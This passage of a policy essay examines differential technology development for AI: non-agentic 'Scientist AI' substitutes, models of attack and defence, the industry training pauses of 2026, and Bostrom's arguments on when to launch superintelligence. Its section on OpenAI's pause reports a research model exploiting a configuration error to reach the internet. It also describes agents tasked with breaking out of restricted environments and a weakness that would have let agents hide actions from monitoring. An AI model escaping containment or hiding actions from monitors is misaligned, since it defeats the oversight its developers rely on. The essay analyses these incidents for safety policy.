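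Narrow scientific models are less ambitious, but they already exist. AlphaFold, for example, can save biologists months of laboratory work without needing to plan anything. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could use a general, non-agentic system to train more models of this kind, each knowing only one field. They also think developers could safely operate some narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, by limiting what the agents know and can do. They add that several narrow systems might still collude.

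A narrow model is unlikely to escape human control, but people could still misuse it, as discussed earlier for AlphaFold. Narrow models can also replace agents only for particular tasks. For example, a company cannot use AlphaFold to run its customer service.

### Would agents win anyway?

The main objection to all of these proposals is that agents are more useful, as Gwern Branwen's well-known essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues. A tool gives advice and leaves a person to act, which is slow. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an AI system needs 10 seconds for each, and a person needs two minutes to check and carry out each suggestion. An agent working alone finishes in about 17 minutes. A person using the tool needs more than three and a half hours, which the employer has to pay for. As AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the total time.

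Bengio and colleagues recognise that companies and countries competing for profit or military advantage tend to choose more autonomous systems, even if everyone would be safer with less autonomous ones. A careful company that sold only tools might lose its customers.

The other difficulty is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. In a method Bengio and colleagues describe, a user repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has a program carry out each answer, and includes the results in the next question. The program might be quite short. This is a serious disadvantage compared with the CFC case, because nobody could easily turn HFC-134a back into CFC-12 at home, and governments could focus on a few chemical producers.

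#### The replies

In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio calls the supposed need for agents a false choice, and science is his best example. He and his colleagues describe a cycle in which Scientist AI proposes theories and suggests an experiment to distinguish them, people run the experiment, and the result is added to the data. One reliable experiment can decide between two equally likely theories if they predict opposite results, but it is a waste of money if they predict the same result. The system can tell these cases apart without wanting either theory to be true.

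This reply is fairly convincing for research in which experiments take weeks, because a few minutes of human attention hardly slow the work. It is less convincing for programming or office work, where the steps are short and people want to hand over the whole job.

To reduce the risk of Scientist AI being converted into a dangerous agent, Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy check questions and answers for danger, and they also call for security measures and laws. Any ability to act would be in separate code that people can inspect. An agent built this way would at least start without hidden goals of its own, which removes one source of danger. But its user could still give it a harmful goal, and they acknowledge in the 2025 paper that asking for action plans could bring back risky intermediate aims even when the goal looks harmless. Someone who stole a copy could also leave out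 the checks.

Another hope is that safer ways to get the benefits of AI would make it easier for countries to agree on rules against the most dangerous systems. The Montreal Protocol gives this idea some support, since governments tightened it as substitutes for CFCs became available. But those substitutes did nearly everything CFCs had done, and an AI system limited to answering questions would not replace a riskier one as fully.

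#### Evidence on demand

In June 2025, TIME reported that companies including OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees that could do practically any job. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), relaying an interview with Fortune, says Bengio recognises that most leading laboratories are still betting on agents because they hope for immediate profits and lower costs. The automated alignment researchers described earlier cost far less than human ones, which helps explain why agents appeal even to people working on safety.

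LawZero is researching agentic extensions of its predictor. This is sensible if developers will build agents anyway, but it suggests that the organisation does not expect pure prediction to satisfy everyone.

This evidence shows that companies want AI that completes work, and for those customers an AI that only gives advice, even better advice, would not be a close substitute. It does not show what customers would choose if an equally capable non-agentic system were on sale, because no such system exists. A person does not have to check every step an agent takes. In the example above, the job would take about 27 minutes if the person checked only the five riskiest steps. An agent with a good guardrail might therefore keep most of its customers, while a tool that cannot act would lose many of them.

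### A new model or a modified one?

Some proposals could count as either substitutes or safety technologies. For example, a developer might remove documents about dangerous pathogens from the training data of a general language model. This is a safety technology if the result is considered a modified version of the developer's usual product, and a substitute if it is considered a different model. As with the landmine that deactivates itself, the definitions do not specify how large a change has to be to make something a substitute.

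How much protection a filtered model provides depends on whether an unfiltered one stays available. If the developer releases only the filtered version, its customers get the safer product without having to be persuaded. But if a rival still offers an unfiltered model, the filtered one has to compete with it. Most customers might not notice the difference, because few of them need detailed advice on dangerous viruses, but anyone who wants to build a biological weapon will use the rival's model. Filtering by one company therefore gives little protection against a determined attacker who has a choice of models, even if that company has most of the market.

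Filtering also addresses only one risk. A model trained without information about pathogens could still deceive its users, break into computers or act as an agent. It might also be able to look up the missing information online, so the developer would have to consider what the model can access as well as what it has learned.

### Which proposals pass the tests?

| Proposal | Similar benefit | Less risk | Tolerable cost | Something that moves users across |
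|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI as a research tool | For prediction and scientific theories, if it works | Probably for hidden goals, but not for misuse | Unknown, with expensive training | Trustworthy answers might attract scientists, but not people who want to delegate work |
| Comprehensive AI services | Possibly for most jobs | Only if the boundaries between services hold | Unknown | Nothing obvious, since one general system is more convenient |
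| Narrow scientific models | Yes, for particular tasks | Yes for loss of control, but misuse remains | Yes, in established uses | Better or faster results |
| General model without hazardous data | Yes, for most users | For some kinds of misuse | Probably | The developer can withdraw the old version, but rivals may keep theirs |

Only narrow scientific models clearly pass all four tests today, and only for a small part of what people want from AI. A funder who wants new drugs or materials can support these models without waiting for the argument about agents to be settled. Data filtering nearly passes them for biological misuse, provided every developer of a capable model adopts it.

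Research on Scientist AI may not succeed, but it is worth some public money because companies selling agents have little reason to develop a rival to them, and because the work may produce a useful guardrail even if it never produces a substitute. For delegated work, though, Scientist AI currently fails the first test as well as the fourth. A legal deadline could push CFC users towards HFC-134a because it could cool their food. A similar deadline for agents would leave many users without a replacement, so they would have a much stronger reason to resist it.

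## Does the principle call for slowing AI itself?

No close substitute for AI agents is ready, so a government worried about them may turn to the other half of the principle, holding back the risky technology. Sandbrink and colleagues would delay risk-increasing technologies, and later versions of their abstract also propose halting them. AI fits their definition of a risk-increasing technology, since it could cause a catastrophe. But AI also repairs software and helps to design vaccines. A government that applied the definitions to AI as a whole would have to both speed it up and slow it down.

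On a more useful reading, the principle calls for delaying particular AI capabilities until protections against them are ready. It supports slowing AI in general only where nobody can separate the dangerous capabilities from the rest.

### A technology with too many uses to label

AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with so many uses that nobody can attribute its benefits and harms to a single application. Electricity, another such technology, powers both hospitals and munitions factories, and judging whether electricity is good or bad overall would not help anyone decide whether to build either.

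Sandberg's warning about general-purpose technologies, mentioned earlier, is based on this mixture of uses. He also doubts that people would give AI up, because it promises to multiply human skill almost without limit. He thinks making AI safe is the most plausible way to avoid the danger. He prefers speeding up protection to slowing the risky technology, though he grants that slowing can be important. AI's appeal is a good reason to doubt that anyone could stop it permanently, but a weaker reason to doubt that governments or companies could delay parts of it by a year or two.

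The mathematician John von Neumann raised a similar doubt about all technology in 1955. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) quotes his view that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs", because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together. Von Neumann thought military secrecy lasted perhaps five years, and that any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within ten. Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, replies that several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. His reply seems right, because the principle concerns when technologies arrive.

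### Slowing capabilities instead

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI tools that worry biosecurity researchers, based on how each adds to the danger. Large language models mainly widen access to abilities that experts already have. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other agents, mainly increase the maximum harm a skilled group could do.

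His example of the first danger is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons effort failed. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and the written protocols, but could not complete an important laboratory step. An AI assistant that helped him find his mistakes might have helped him succeed. A well-informed assistant could also explain undocumented tricks, though some skills, such as a steady hand with a pipette, are hard to pass on in words.

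Design tools matter more to people who already have such skills. Some biologists think evolution forces a trade-off between how easily a pathogen spreads and how badly it harms its host, and Sandbrink worries that design tools could remove it. The tools could also produce harmful sequences unlike any on the lists that DNA suppliers check.

His observations of the models are now out of date. He tested ChatGPT in June 2023 and cited a one-hour exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to learn about potential pandemic viruses. He pointed out that the exercise could not show what the chatbots added, because it had no comparison group using a search engine. He called many of the risks speculative and expected AI to do scientific work with little human help only in the longer term. By August 2026, the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues were choosing, running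 and writing up experiments on their own for up to 48 hours. Those experiments were about training AI models and took place entirely on computers, so they provide little evidence about whether a novice with a chatbot could succeed in a biology laboratory.

The distinction has held up better than the tests. Suppose language models multiply the number of people who could attempt an attack by ten, and design tools multiply the deaths from each attack by ten. Together they multiply expected deaths by a hundred, but holding back either one reduces that to ten. A government can therefore choose whichever delay would harm society less. That probably means delaying the most dangerous functions of the design tools, because far fewer people need them. The government would have to act before release, because developers often published design tools openly in 2023 and nobody can recall a published model.

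Sandbrink, who led the paper restating the principle, recommends independent tests before release, careful decisions about who gets access, and mandatory screening of DNA orders with software that predicts what a sequence would build. None of these measures requires slowing AI as a whole, which suggests that the principle doesn't necessarily call for it.

The distinction between his two classes may not last, since he expects that language models trained further on biological data could become the most powerful design tools. Classifying by capability also helps much less with misalignment. A developer can sell a model that withholds advice about viruses, but it cannot easily withhold the ability to plan and act, which is what customers of an AI agent pay for. If the danger is a system too capable for its developers to control, slowing the dangerous capability is nearly the same as slowing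 frontier AI.

### Does faster progress favour defence?

Slowing a whole field also slows the defences that come out of it. In an appendix to his report, Clancy sets out a small model in which faster science improves the balance between defence and attack. His report is about biology and leaves aside the risks of AI itself, but the model is simple enough to apply more widely. It makes three assumptions:

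1. The stock of technological capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of them is safe and a share o is offensive.
2. Large organisations, such as governments, can use a new capability at once. Small groups have to wait T years, until it is cheaper.
3. Only small groups use the offensive capabilities. Most people do not want to hurt others, so those who do have trouble recruiting.

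After t years, large organisations have (1 + g)ᵗ times the original stock and small groups have (1 + g)ᵗ⁻ᵀ times. Dividing the safe capabilities of the large organisations by the offensive capabilities of the small groups gives:

safe ÷ offensive = s(1 + g)ᵀ ÷ o

Suppose s and o are equal and small groups are 20 years behind. The ratio is 1.81 if capabilities grow by 3 per cent a year and 2.65 if they grow by 5 per cent. Faster growth leaves an attacker with 20-year-old tools further behind, so in this model slowing science helps the attacker.

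The lag is the important assumption, and Clancy has some evidence for it. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project employed about one in every thousand American workers, and only states have ever built such a weapon. The companies behind the mRNA vaccines for Covid each employ thousands of people. Defenders can also recruit openly. In 2020, 4–5% of new scientific papers were about Covid.

A better ratio does not necessarily mean less danger, because faster science also gives attackers more capabilities. In the example, small groups would have 78 per cent more offensive capabilities after 50 years at 5 per cent growth than at 3 per cent. If one of them were a weapon that no defence could stop, having many defences against other weapons would help little.

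#### When AI removes the lag

AI may break the assumption about the lag. In an earlier article for his newsletter, New Things Under the Sun, Clancy imagines a clever, moderately wealthy and highly disturbed person working with a language model that has learned the whole scientific literature. His model represents this with x, the share of the large organisations' extra capabilities that AI opens to small groups. The ratio becomes:

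safe ÷ offensive = s ÷ o[(1 − x) ÷ (1 + g)ᵀ + x]

Clancy's printed version ends in 1 instead of x. This must be a slip, because setting x to zero should give back the first formula, and only the corrected version does. With s equal to o and T at 20 years, it gives:

| Share of the gap that AI closes (x) | Ratio at 3% growth | Ratio at 5% growth | Improvement from faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
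| 0% | 1.81 | 2.65 | 47% |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1.45 | 13% |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.07 | 2% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |

Faster science still helps as long as small groups lag at all, but the benefit shrinks quickly. When AI closes the whole gap, the ratio is s ÷ o, and the speed of science no longer affects it. The outcome then depends on which technologies people develop, which is what differential technology development tries to influence. Before that point, a government can try to keep x low by restricting who may use the most dangerous capabilities. The model is therefore a reasonable argument against slowing science across the board, but it also supports restricting access to AI.

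Faster progress does not help with misalignment, because a misaligned system runs on the newest hardware inside a large organisation. Unlike a small group, it does not have to wait for the technology to get cheaper, so there is no lag to exploit.

Clancy gives this effect little weight. He was surprised that his results hardly changed when he included the possibility that better science would reduce biological risk. Even under the more pessimistic of his two sets of forecasts, including it made an extra year of science only 6 per cent more valuable. He wants faster science mainly because science has made people much healthier and richer.

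Clancy advises funders to pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals, mostly without considering how they interact. Sandbrink and colleagues base their whole approach on those interactions. The disagreement is smaller for AI, because Clancy makes an exception for fields where the risks are unusually salient, such as gain-of-function research, and AI now looks like one of those fields.

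#### What waiting has to achieve

Clancy's newsletter article also describes a 2023 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. If doubling people's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If well-being has an upper limit, people should stop after four or five years, when the total risk is about 4 per cent.

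In both cases the yearly risk is fixed, so people can only choose when to stop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to thinking of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. If six months of safety work halved the yearly risk in Jones's example, the chance of disaster over ten years of use would fall from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent, but six months' growth would be lost. A six-month delay in which nobody improved the safeguards would only postpone the same risk.

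### The delays of 2026

By this standard, the value of the 2026 delays at AI companies depends on what the companies did with the time. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which is very close to the restated principle. His November sequel announced two measures at Anthropic and proposed a law. OpenAI had already paused training once that autumn.

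| Measure | Length | Trigger | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Work on the company's defences continued |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, but a decision to require better security and alignment | Smaller research projects continue |
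| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Concern about AI that improves itself without human involvement | Safety and security research |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | About 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend | A large gain in capability | Limited exceptions for safety and security work |

#### OpenAI's pause

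Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's pause. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the research model had exploited a configuration error. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI then resumed reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and internal use of its most advanced models. The models now train without internet access.

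This put better containment before further training at one company, but it would have had little effect on the rest of the industry. The containment may also be incomplete. In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

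#### Anthropic's postponed training run

Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a language model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week pause very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

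Those short leads limit how much one company's delay can help everyone else. If the leading company waits, the first dangerous system is postponed by the length of the delay or by the company's lead over the nearest developer that does not wait, whichever is shorter. Suppose the leading American company would build such a system in 12 months, its closest American rival in 14 and a Chinese company in 20, while the safeguard would take 24.

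- If the leader alone waits six weeks, the gap between the danger and the safeguard shrinks from 12 months to ten and a half.
- If it alone waits six months, the gap shrinks only to ten, because the rival gets there first.
- If both American companies wait six months, the gap shrinks to six.
- If they both wait a year, it shrinks only to four, because the Chinese company gets there first.

Developing safeguards faster has no such limit, provided the other companies adopt them. Anthropic's staff changes are therefore potentially more important than its training delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. It has also begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive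 models. If that prevents theft, it preserves the lag in Clancy's model, because a thief with a copy of an AI model does not have to wait for it to get cheaper.

Outsiders can do little to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The smaller research projects will recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied in January. Until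 then, nobody can tell whether Anthropic is putting safeguards in place before the training run or only postponing the run.

#### Giving safety work the first turn

The 14-day wait is a small measure, but it applies the principle more directly than either pause. Safety researchers can use a new model immediately, while researchers trying to build a more capable successor have to wait. If a company trained a frontier model every 90 days and needed each model to start building the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days. A legally required wait of 90 days would double it to 180. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

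The exemption depends on distinguishing safety work from capability work, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which is which. The objection is fair, because a method that stops a model from inventing facts is both safety research and product development. Amodei's proposed law would help by giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Restricted release instead gives defenders access first. OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. If the people with access use these capabilities to repair software, they can make the repairs before most attackers have the same tool. Of the measures taken in 2026, this one most plausibly changed the order in which technologies arrived beyond a single company, but the effect lasts only until a less careful developer releases something comparable. Anthropic had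 earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

#### Who could slow everyone down?

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down, but added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Appeals such as the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" do not create such an agreement.

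On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Before moving to the next level of capability, a company would have to demonstrate safeguards for the current one, starting by showing that people can monitor and understand what the model is doing. This would make developing safeguards first something closer to a rule. But UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that the proposal specifies neither a role for government nor a penalty for companies that ignore it.

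Companies cannot easily fix this by agreement, because competition law might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an arrangement would be legal. A statute would remove the problem, but President Trump was sceptical of the September calls to slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for AI training, also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. The government does seem open to some oversight, since by August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Lotz adds that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing.

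Even an American law would face the limit in the example above. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

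Their disagreement depends largely on how far away the safeguards are. A few extra months would be very useful to software companies that already have fixes to install, or to DNA suppliers preparing for the screening rules that take full effect in October 2027. If a reliable method of aligning superintelligent AI is many years away, as Lifland believes, a few months would make little difference to whether it arrives before the AI does.

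## How does its advice on AI differ from that of the existential-risk version?

A slowdown long enough to make superintelligent AI safe would also leave people exposed for longer to wars, engineered diseases and other dangers, some of which such an AI might prevent. People who use Bostrom's existential-risk version of differential technology development count this longer exposure as a reason against waiting. Someone who applies the restatement only to the risk from AI does not have to consider it, so the two versions can give opposite advice about the same delay.

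### What each version tries to reduce

*Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's 2019 advice, which applies "especially" to technologies that raise existential risk and to those that reduce existential risks "posed by nature or by other technologies". Sandbrink and colleagues instead aim to reduce specific risks across a technology portfolio.

| | Existential-risk version | Restatement |
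|---|---|---|
| What people try to minimise | Total existential risk, whatever its source | A specific risk across a technology portfolio |
| Harms that count | Mainly extinction or a drastic, permanent loss of humanity's potential | Insidious harm as well as catastrophe, if a technology causes it |
| Time horizon | The whole future of life that began on Earth | None specified, so it depends on the named risk |
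| Who should act | Anyone who can influence technology on humanity's behalf, especially policymakers | Governments, philanthropists and companies |
| How binding the advice is | A general strategy of slowing some technologies and speeding up others | A principle that "calls for" action in 2022, but something to consider in later drafts |

Some of these differences rarely change a decision. Bostrom's recommendation to slow some technologies and speed up others is worded more firmly than the restatement's later drafts, but policymakers can ignore either. The two versions also have much the same audience, since policymakers who act on humanity's behalf usually work for governments.

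The choice of which harms count matters more. An AI tool that protects hospitals from extortion by hackers clearly reduces a harm that counts under the restatement. Bostrom's word "especially" allows for such harms, but someone trying to minimise existential risk would give the tool little weight, because humanity would survive the attacks without it.

The two versions also differ on natural dangers. Bostrom would want a system for deflecting asteroids sooner, because it reduces existential risk. Under the restatement, it is not a risk-reducing technology, because no technology causes asteroids. This matters for AI because Bostrom expects superintelligence to protect against natural disasters, among other benefits.

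### State risks and step risks

The harm from waiting depends on whether a risk accumulates over time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular state, and a step risk as one that comes from moving to a new state. Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction. A large asteroid hitting the Earth is a state risk, because it is more likely to happen over ten years than over nine. The weapon in the earlier example was also a state risk, because it carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a defence existed.

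In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) illustrates both kinds of risk with a medical comparison. A patient with severe heart disease faces a state risk, a small daily chance of dying that adds up over time. Bypass surgery could end most of that danger, but it carries a step risk because the patient might die on the operating table. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon makes sense only if the operation becomes safer fast enough to make up for the extra time with the disease.

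People can reduce a state risk by leaving the dangerous state sooner or by making it less dangerous. They reduce a step risk by preparing better. Taking the step slowly or postponing it helps only if somebody uses the time to make it safer.

EA Forum calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. It also infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because people cause most of it and human-made risks tend to be step risks. That inference seems too quick, since the risk of nuclear war is human-made but accumulates for as long as countries keep the weapons.

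AI may not be purely a step risk either. In Jones's model, discussed earlier, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each year of use, which makes it a state risk. The step description fits best if there is one decisive launch and the system, if successful, keeps people safe afterwards. If companies release a long series of systems with imperfect safeguards, people face some risk every year, and getting through a single transition does not end it.

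### Superintelligence as a remedy for other dangers

Bostrom argues for developing superintelligence before some other dangerous technologies because it could then reduce other risks. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of a chapter in his book, quotes him as expecting superintelligence to leave natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics "virtually eliminated". Sandberg describes the same argument for human-made dangers. A safe superintelligence might detect and solve problems in nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly any other field that threatens the world, so it would be better to develop superintelligence before those fields mature.

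The order matters because superintelligence would help with the dangers of nanotechnology more than the reverse. Suppose that superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology each bring a one-off 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive each danger separately, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

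Letting nanotechnology come first might still give AI researchers more time. With a nanotechnology risk of 5 per cent, that order would be as safe as developing AI first if the AI risk fell from 10 to about 5.3 per cent in the meantime, since 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90. With a nanotechnology risk of 10 per cent, even perfectly safe AI would only bring the chance of a safe outcome back up to 90 per cent.

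In 2014, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early in the sequence of dangerous technologies, but he did not want people to rush towards it. A government could ensure that superintelligence came before nanotechnology without hurrying AI, by slowing nanotechnology down. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post discussing the book, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. A major reason was that he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI.

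The post also relays Kenzi Amodei's objection to that low estimate, which is based on the Great Filter, the idea that some obstacle stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. If part of the obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, the years before superintelligence could be more dangerous than they look. An AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space, so the apparent emptiness of space is weaker evidence of danger from AI than of other dangers. But nobody knows where the obstacle lies, and the idea is too speculative to give policymakers an estimate of yearly risk.

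Sandberg takes the argument for superintelligence seriously without endorsing it. He says it supports a "cautious but speedy approach" to AI, and that people working on AI safety still debate whether it is correct and how to share the risks and costs fairly. He also thinks even superintelligence may be unable to handle some risks, and points out that people are far more intelligent than most animals, yet their own inventions still surprise them.

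### A year's delay

In an invented example, launching superintelligence today would carry a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. A year of safety work would cut that to 9 per cent. Until the launch, other dangers pose a background existential risk of b per year, which a successful superintelligence would end.

If people launch now, their chance of getting through is 0.90. If they wait a year, they have to survive both the year and the launch, so their chance is:

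(1 − b) × 0.91

| Background risk per year | Chance if they launch now | Chance if they wait a year | Existential-risk version | Restatement, applied only to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 90.9% | Wait | Wait |
| 2% | 90.0% | 89.2% | Launch now | Wait |

In the example, a year's work raises the chance of a successful launch from 90 to 91 per cent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 per cent. The existential-risk version favours launching now if the background risk, b, is above 1 − 0.90 ÷ 0.91, which is also about 1.1 per cent. This agrees with a rule from a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, that people should wait until the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the background risk.

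A background risk of 2 per cent a year is very high. Even if nobody built superintelligence, it would mean about a 64 per cent chance of existential catastrophe within fifty years, compared with about 5 per cent at 0.1 per cent a year. Someone who agrees with Bostrom's 2014 view that the background risk is relatively low would therefore probably choose to wait under either version.

#### When to stop waiting

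The two versions can also differ about how long to wait. Suppose safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, from 10 to 9 to 8.1 per cent and so on. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, someone minimising total existential risk should wait 22 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. By then the overall chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe has risen from 90 to about 97 per cent, and any further delay would add more background risk than it removed from AI.

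Someone who considered only the AI risk would never have a reason to launch, because each further year of delay would make AI slightly safer. The restatement gives a reason to delay but no rule for deciding when a delay has gone on too long.

Sandbrink and colleagues did not mean anyone to decide on the launch this way, since they want people to weigh other considerations afterwards. A government that followed this advice could consider the other dangers then and might well decide to launch, but its reason for launching would not come from their principle.

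#### Changing the assumptions

The case for launching in the 2 per cent example is fragile. If Sandberg's doubts are justified and superintelligence removes only half of the background risk, people who launch now still face a 1 per cent risk during the coming year. Their chance of surviving that year is 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1 per cent, slightly worse than the 89.2 per cent if they waited.

The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety work to be unusually productive just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. If a year's pause at that point cut the AI risk from 10 to 5 per cent, and the background risk were 2 per cent, people would have a 93.1 per cent chance of avoiding both, and both versions would favour the pause. But he warns that systems this capable could also make the world more dangerous,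 for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. In this example, the pause would no longer be worthwhile if the background risk rose above about 5.3 per cent.

A government might also prioritise its own survival over humanity's. A war could destroy a country without ending civilisation, so a threatened government might reasonably estimate its own background risk at 2 per cent a year when humanity's is only 0.1 per cent. It would then prefer to launch now, although humanity would be safer if it waited. Some governments may therefore be unwilling to minimise the risk to everyone, as Bostrom's version requires.

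#### Choosing a different risk

The restatement does not always favour delay. Suppose the whole 2 per cent background risk comes from engineered pandemics. A superintelligence that could detect and stop them would be a defensive technology, so a health department trying to reduce that risk would want it soon. A department responsible for AI safety would be applying the restatement just as correctly if it wanted to delay the same system.

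To settle the disagreement, the government would have to express both risks in the same unit and compare the totals, as the formula above does. The restatement allows this, since its 2024 abstract refers to "specific risks" in the plural. But it provides no common unit, whereas Bostrom's version uses the probability of existential catastrophe.

### Bostrom's 2026 case for speed

Bostrom is much more impatient in his recent paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which readers could easily mistake for an application of his original principle. But in it he asks what would be best for people alive now, and leaves aside future generations, whose possible loss is the main reason for concern about existential risk.

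His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching now has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases the average remaining lifespan when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

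This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it does not show that anyone should accept such a risk when they could wait for a safer system. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Under many of his assumptions, he recommends getting a system ready quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

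Bostrom puts current deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 1.4 billion over the 22-year wait in the earlier example. None of those deaths is an existential catastrophe, so they have no direct weight in the existential-risk version, or in the restatement when the named risk is AI. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could prevent many of them has a serious reason to develop it faster, but both versions leave that reason to a later stage of deliberation.

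The forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains that Bostrom had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside and might never finish it. The paper does mention his 2003 finding that, when future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. One critic in the LessWrong discussion expected people to cite the paper as a general argument for acceleration. The reply was that the paper's stance is not necessarily correct, but could be one part of a more plausible view.

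In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His alarm is understandable, since a company could quote the 97 per cent figure without its assumptions. But Bostrom changed what he was trying to maximise, so the paper is not evidence that the existential-risk version now favours speed.

### A funder choosing between four projects

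Few people will decide when to launch a superintelligence, but many funders have to choose between AI projects. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes policy ideas for managing AI that automates AI research. They include making models safer, improving society's resilience, developing verification technology, and moving computing power and talent towards new applications. A government that adopted them would still have to decide which projects to fund first.

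Suppose a funder can support only one of these:

- interpretability research on advanced AI systems
- an AI tool that finds software flaws and writes patches for them
- a non-agentic science model similar to Scientist AI, which would answer questions without pursuing goals
- a more capable general agent.

The table gives invented estimates of how each grant would change the chance of existential catastrophe, in parts per million. A negative number means less risk. The estimates in the last column are for a background risk 20 times higher, which makes any help against other dangers worth 20 times as much.

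| Project | AI misalignment | Misuse of AI | Other dangers | Total at 0.1% background risk | Total at 2% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | −20 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Automated patching | −2 | −4 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Non-agentic science model | −10 | +4 | −1 | −7 | −26 |
| More capable general agent | +20 | +4 | −2 | +22 | −16 |

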